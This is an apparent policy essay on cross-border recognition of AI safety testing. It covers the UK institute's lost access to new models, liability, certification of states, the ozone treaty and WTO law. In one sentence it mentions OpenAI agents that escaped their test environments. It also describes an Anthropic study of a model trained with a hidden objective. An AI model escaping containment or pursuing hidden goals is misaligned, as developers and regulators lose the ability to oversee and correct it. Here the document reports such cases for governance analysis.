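Britain's institute lost access to new models in September. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them.

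The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a group of American organisations. Asked for a reason, a senior American official said, "Because they're American companies".

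The official also said, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), that the White House wanted American systems to be secure before companies shared the models with partners. The concern is reasonable because a model that finds unknown software flaws lets its first users repair them or attack others. But it is a weaker reason to keep the model from a close ally's testers, who might find faults that the Americans had missed.

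On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Straits Times noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded to questions about the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. By 9 September, Anthropic had already declined to submit a model, so the institute probably waited at least a month for that one.

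Britain was unusually well placed to regain its access. It is a close ally of the United States, and Bloomberg, cited by Stan, describes its institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Yet it lost access because of a request to two companies, and regained it through private lobbying. Kenya or Singapore would have had less influence in Washington. The EU's power to demand access might not have helped, because it depends largely on a model being on the European market, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations.

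A written access agreement would be the most direct remedy. It could give American testers a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to examine a new model first, and then require the developer to share it with named partners. This would meet the White House's security concern while preventing an indefinite delay. However, the United States would have to accept a limit on its discretion, and it could still withdraw in a crisis. Testers could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, which would reduce the risk of theft but leave the home government in control of who could enter.

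Testing open models avoids the problem, but AISI found in 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in hacking ability as quickly. A government that could test only open models would therefore tend to learn about new dangers after others had faced them.

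The evidence behind a safety assessment can be as hard to obtain as the model itself. In August the Trump administration met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review for closed models, but TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. If the tests and pass marks stay secret, another country can accept an American approval only without checking the basis for it. Governments can share confidential reports, as Britain and Canada now plan to do, but this helps close allies and leaves out most of the countries that cannot run their own tests.

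### Trust, liability and trade

Even with full access, a government must decide whether the foreign regulator is competent. UN India's *AI explained*, an account of the UN panel's July report, says there are more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, but people rarely test whether they work. It also says that many safety assessments come from the companies that develop the technology. A state that accepts a foreign approval may therefore unknowingly rely on a company's own tests.

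Laboratories in other fields prove their competence through blind tests, in which an organiser who knows the right answer sends them identical samples. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar with AI in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed.

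Governments could give national institutes a similar exercise before agreeing to recognise their findings. This would be fairer than judging an institute by its budget, and a small institute that did well could win trust quickly. But a good result would show only that testers could find the kind of fault the organisers had planted. Governments might also refuse to take part if a poor result could become public, so the first rounds would probably have to be confidential.

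Liability for a wrong approval also makes states cautious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim for compensation over faulty implants that TÜV Rheinland had certified in a 2017 ruling, but French appeal courts held the company liable in 2021. Both countries were subject to the same EU law on medical devices, but national law decided who had to pay.

Liability for a mistaken approval would be harder to settle for AI if the approval came from a government. Suppose Canada relied on a British finding that a model was safe, and the model then injured Canadians. Canadian law allows people to sue a foreign state over injuries in Canada, but the victims might struggle to prove that the British testers owed them a duty of care. The Canadian government might argue that it had reasonably trusted a competent partner. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier for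 injured people to claim against software manufacturers, but it does not decide what one state owes another for a mistaken approval.

Chin and colleagues recommend more standardised liability rules for autonomous vehicles. Cars are a sensible place to start, because insurers have long experience of accidents and can estimate their cost. An agreement could require the manufacturer to carry insurance in every country that accepts the car's approval. For frontier models, the worst losses could be larger than any insurer would cover, and the approving state would be unlikely to promise to pay them just to save its partner the cost of a second test. Liability rules could therefore support recognition for cars and medical software long before they do for frontier models.

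Safety standards can also protect domestic companies. Wasi and colleagues warn that this happens when established companies control a standard, when using it requires proprietary tools, or when smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. In 2003, for example, China announced that all wireless networking equipment sold there must use a Chinese encryption standard. Foreign manufacturers would have had to obtain the technology through designated Chinese companies, some of them competitors. China postponed the rule in 2004 after the United States objected. Such cases are hard to judge because the safety argument can be partly genuine, as it was here. The international standard at the time had serious security weaknesses.

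Google and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, would both save money if one set of tests could satisfy several countries' rules. The study by Faveri and colleagues received funding from Google's charitable arm, and the one by Chin and colleagues received funding from SenseTime. This funding does not make the research wrong, but a government considering recognition should also seek evidence from people with no financial interest in the outcome.

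Wasi and colleagues suggest open standards, transparent decisions and free reference software to prevent this kind of abuse. These measures would help small companies and make it easier to spot a rule written for one manufacturer. They would do less about the rivalry between the United States and China, where each government suspects that the other's standards serve that country's industry or intelligence services. Butcher reports that Britain intends to pursue common international safety standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so the talks could include them, but Trump's view that American developers should largely police themselves makes an agreement on binding rules unlikely.

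### What each obstacle blocks

The obstacles matter more the more a state relies on another's judgement. Differences between laws hardly affect whether it accepts another state's test results, but they are a strong reason to reject that state's rules as a whole. Secrecy is a problem even when a state accepts only test results, because a result is of little use if nobody can check how the testers obtained it.

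| Obstacle | Test results | Certificates | Whole rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Blocks, unless both sides use the same tasks, tools and effort | Blocks, because there is no agreed pass mark | Blocks, because neither side can show that the rules protect equally well |
| Change | Partly blocks; the result holds only for the tested version | Blocks, unless the certificate defines which updates it covers | Partly blocks; both sides must agree when a change needs a new assessment |
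| Local validity | Partly blocks; the importing state can add local tests | Partly blocks; the foreign laboratory needs local data and speakers | Blocks where the foreign rules ignore local conditions |
| Different legal duties | Rarely blocks, if the test measured what both laws require | Partly blocks; the laboratory must know and apply the importing state's law | Blocks |
| Access and secrecy | Blocks, if the partner cannot see the model or the evidence | Blocks, if the partner cannot check the certifier's work | Blocks, if the partner cannot see how the rules work in practice |
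| Trust and rivalry | Partly blocks; a second laboratory can repeat doubtful tests | Blocks, where competence or liability is in doubt | Blocks most strongly, because the importing state gives up the most control |

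## Proposals to tie market access and aid to safety standards

Governments lose little by leaving these obstacles in place, because their companies can usually still sell AI abroad. Several proposals would change that by making trade or aid depend on safety rules.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) gives the most detailed design, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify states that regulate AI well enough, and those states would restrict trade with uncertified ones. The plan does not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

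The new body would agree minimum standards with national regulators, and each state would put them into law. For example, a state could require licences to train very large models, to run a company that trains them, and to operate a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

The body would then audit the state's laws and its ability to enforce them. National regulators would still inspect the companies, since few governments would let foreign inspectors learn how their best developers train models. A state with too few experts could ask the body to inspect local companies, but would have to punish violations itself. Lesotho buys its AI from abroad, so it would gain more from the list of certified states, which its health ministry could use to see which countries supervise their developers.

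Certified states would admit an AI product only if all the AI in its supply chain came from other certified states. They could also stop selling chips to uncertified states. Governments normally prefer to let others punish a rule-breaker, because doing so reduces their own trade. But a state might have to adopt these restrictions to get its own certificate, and a government that failed to enforce them would then risk losing its own access.

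Ten states would need ten audits, compared with 45 bilateral recognition agreements. But the certificate would provide less information than a recognised test result, because it would cover a country's regulator rather than any particular model.

Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines based in countries that fall short. Those countries can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the country had resolved the safety concern.

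Trager and colleagues note that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, though better aircraft must explain much of the improvement. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the international standards on money laundering in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. States clearly change their laws to satisfy compliance audits, but the effect on safety is less certain.

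The paper also cites a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that linking a treaty to trade makes it work better. The review found that treaties about trade and finance usually achieved their aims, but this does not show that trade penalties would make other kinds of treaty work. It did find that enforcement was the only design choice that might improve those other treaties.

### If a leading AI power stays out

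In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and that their trade rules would lead the rest to join. Whether this works depends on which players start it.

Imagine a country that earns a profit of P a year from exporting products that use AI. Members of the scheme buy a share s of those products. Meeting the standards would cost the country C a year, and it would have to give up uncertified foreign AI worth B a year. Joining pays when:

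sP > C + B

Suppose the profit is $500 million, members buy 40 per cent of the products and compliance costs $100 million. If every important AI supplier is certified, B is zero, and joining protects $200 million of profit at a cost of $100 million. If the United States stays out and the members' share falls to 25 per cent, joining protects only $125 million, a net gain of $25 million. The country would then be better off outside if American AI were worth more than $25 million a year to it, and for most economies of any size it is worth far more.

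Trager and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that the departure of a key state could set off a series of departures, and that any agreement that survived would be weaker, with optional trade restrictions. The United States now opposes global governance of AI, so the scheme might have to begin in this weaker form.

Certifying countries rather than developers also penalizes careful companies for their government's choices. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, but members would have to exclude their models if the United States had no certificate. A better design would let developers in uncertified countries qualify by submitting to inspection themselves.

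Members would have some leverage over the supply of chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. However, the United States could retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes restricting trade in chips alone, under a scheme modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would track their most advanced chips and refuse to export large quantities of them to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A state could regain access by complying. This would be simpler to enforce than a ban on AI products because officials can count chips more easily than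 they can trace software. The scheme would achieve little without the United States, which designs most of the chips.

Chinese institutions are likely to see such an agreement as containment. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking and argues that they have failed to stop AI from spreading. Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, which have a commercial interest in ending the controls. A scheme that any country could join by meeting published standards would be easier to defend than controls aimed at one rival, provided China could actually qualify.

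### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund

The treaty to protect the ozone layer combined trade limits with money. From 1990 its members banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they banned exports of the chemicals to those countries. In 1993 they also stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and some other goods containing the chemicals. An outside country could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

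Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and help from a dedicated fund. The fund paid the agreed incremental cost, which is the extra amount a factory would spend to use the new technology. Members set the fund's first three-year budget at $160 million and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992 and took no money from the fund. So some countries probably joined mainly because of the money, and others mainly because of the trade threat.

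The treaty also protected poorer members if the money did not arrive. A country could report that it could not comply for lack of help, and the others could not start proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case.

| Condition | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Tonnes of named chemicals | Chips, but not model copies or abilities |
| Control at the border | Possible, despite some smuggling | Possible for chips and devices; hard for downloads |
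| Main producers inside | Yes, from the start | The United States and China reject outside inspection |
| Substitutes | Becoming available | No agreed safe replacement for the most capable models |
| Companies' interests | American producers wanted rivals under the same rules | Some developers want common rules; others have not signed even voluntary ones |
| Extra cost to poorer members | Calculated factory by factory | Possible to estimate for a regulator; unclear for "AI capacity" |

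AI meets the condition that Trager and colleagues stress, because companies facing strict rules at home want their foreign competitors to face them too. But it lacks the most important condition, the support of the main producers.

The ozone treaty's history also weakens the case for broad import bans. Members considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A finished board shows no trace of the solvent, and a car shows no trace of an AI model that helped design it. Import limits on AI would work better if they covered only models and the products that contain them.

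The fund is easier to copy. Suppose a competent AI regulator costs $2 million a year and Lesotho would have spent $300,000 on one anyway. A fund on the Montreal model would pay the other $1.7 million. At that rate, the 92 countries the UN counts as vulnerable would together need about $156 million a year, and the $3 billion the UN wants for its Global Fund for AI would last about 19 years. The ozone fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, which is about twice as much per year. Paying for a defined duty would also give donors a clearer test of success than whether a country had moved up a tier of AI maturity.

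### What leaders and researchers proposed in 2026

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November, President Macron said that agreeing to the principles of his Paris text should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reported. The nine states that the Dutch government lists as signatories produce about 13 per cent of world output. Adding the rest of the EU would raise that to more than a quarter, roughly the United States' share.

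France could not impose this condition alone, because EU law determines which AI products may enter the single market. EU law already goes further than the Paris text in one respect, by letting the Commission order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the rules. Macron's idea would therefore matter more in countries such as Canada and Japan, which have no such power.

If a signature were enough to gain access, a developer could sign and change little, because several of the promises are vague. Google and Meta, which were not on the list, would lose access until they signed, however well they tested their models. Conditions that officials could check would be fairer. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported that participants in Macron's Paris talks backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents,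 and accountability for developers. A country could require a published assessment before sale and penalise a company that failed to report an incident.

Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados agreed with an interviewer in Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency, saying, "It has to be a condition of the sale". A small state could write this condition into its own contracts. Mottley also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados.

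A contract could give a ministry the right to suspend a service immediately, keep its data and stop paying. This needs no treaty, but the ministry would need another way to do the work, because switching off a model could otherwise close a clinic. Suspending the ministry's service also would not stop an attack from abroad. If an agent running in an American data centre hacked a bank in Barbados, Barbados would need the developer or the US government to act.

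In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, worries that developers will move to countries with lax rules. He proposes that governments agree on core safety standards and recognise certificates based on them. To enter a market, a developer would need a "governance passport", an auditable record of how it had trained, tested and monitored its model.

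A rule that applies where a company sells works well against this kind of avoidance, because the company must still comply after moving its laboratory. It would also spare small companies from dealing with dozens of separate systems. But a passport would only record what a developer had done, and governments would still have to agree on which results were good enough. It would also not cover models that developers use only internally. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in July had not been sold, and only rules on development, such as the licences in the certification plan, could cover a case like that.

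Camelli and de Mooij (2026), two New York University researchers, propose a less demanding arrangement in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments would negotiate a "roadmap" with six annexes. One annex would set a minimum standard for documentation, including a system's risk class and what its developer must disclose. It would also show how different countries' requirements correspond and provide templates for mutual recognition. The UN would help countries reach agreements, and existing standards bodies would continue their technical work.

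Templates would save officials from drafting each agreement from scratch, though ten countries would still need the same number of agreements. Small ministries would benefit most because they could start from a text that other governments had already checked. Officials would still have to decide whether a partner's testers were competent, which is harder than drafting.

Another annex would create a voluntary trust fund and regional computing centres. Camelli and de Mooij put money and recognition in one package but don't make either depend on the other, so a country could take the money without adopting the standards, or adopt them and receive no money. The plan also needs a stronger mandate, because Camelli and de Mooij want the process to deliver a negotiated roadmap within 24 months, but the UN's Global Dialogue does not negotiate texts and has no regular budget of its own.

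### Whether trade law allows it

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has already ruled on a scheme that certified countries. The United States once barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had discriminated unfairly by expecting other countries to copy its programme, negotiating seriously with only some of them, and rejecting shrimp caught with turtle-safe equipment if the boat came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that were equally effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

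An AI scheme could therefore be lawful if it accepted equivalent rules, negotiated with every affected country and gave careful developers in uncertified countries another way to enter the market. Trager and colleagues expect their restrictions to pass the WTO's necessity test, which weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. They are probably too confident that no such alternative is available. A complaining government could argue that testing each model would protect people just as well as excluding a whole country, and the importing states would have to show why it would not.

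Governments may worry less about losing a trade case than about retaliation. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. No country ever brought a GATT or WTO case against the ozone treaty's trade limits, probably because nearly all the governments that might have complained had joined the treaty.

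### Small markets, gatekeeping and regional pooling

Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that slowing AI could let a few countries or companies control access to it, Jahangir and Hendrix reported. Pakistan has experience of systems that tie access to markets or finance to standards. Besides joining the shrimp complaint, it was from 2018 to 2022 on the Financial Action Task Force's list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The task force is one of the models for jurisdictional certification. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

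The warning applies most directly to chip restrictions. A country with no AI regulator would fail certification and lose access to advanced chips, even if nobody there could train a dangerous model. The NPT is an awkward model for the same reason. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire them, and India and Pakistan never joined.

Exempting countries that neither train frontier models nor host very large data centres would remove much of the unfairness. Poorer countries also need votes. Trager and colleagues consider reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states to persuade them to join, which would strengthen the gatekeeping complaint. The ozone fund's committee has equal numbers of richer and poorer members, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. An AI body could use that rule at least for decisions about funding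 and refusing certificates.

Small states have the opposite problem when they set conditions of their own, because a supplier can leave. If a company earned $50,000 a year from X-ray software in each of ten small countries, and each country required its own $100,000 test, the tests would cost $1 million, twice the company's annual earnings from all ten. One test accepted by all ten countries would cost about ten weeks' earnings, so the company would have good reason to stay.

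Regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing new medicines together in 2013, and other southern African countries later joined them. One regulator leads each assessment, another checks it, and the group makes a recommendation, but every country takes its own final decision. Lesotho and its neighbours could assess medical AI in the same way.

The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* similarly argues that stronger regional capacity may be more valuable than isolated national AI institutes, and points to the AI council of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, as a start. It proposes that regional networks develop local expertise and share methods, test data and incident reports with the rest of the world. Faveri and colleagues describe a related effort in South-East Asia, where governments are negotiating a digital economy agreement meant to harmonise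 national AI policies. Neither example yet shows that countries in a region can test a model together and act on the result.

Pooling can also be slow. The African Medicines Agency's founding treaty entered into force in November 2021, but the agency did not appoint its first director-general until 2025. A southern African scheme would depend heavily on South Africa, which has most of the region's money and specialists, so smaller members would need a guaranteed say in which products to test first.

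Regional pooling suits AI tools that read X-rays or score credit much better than it suits frontier models. A shared laboratory could test a frontier model once it was on sale, but it would need the developer's cooperation to get access earlier. Even ten small markets together would give an American or Chinese company little reason to agree.
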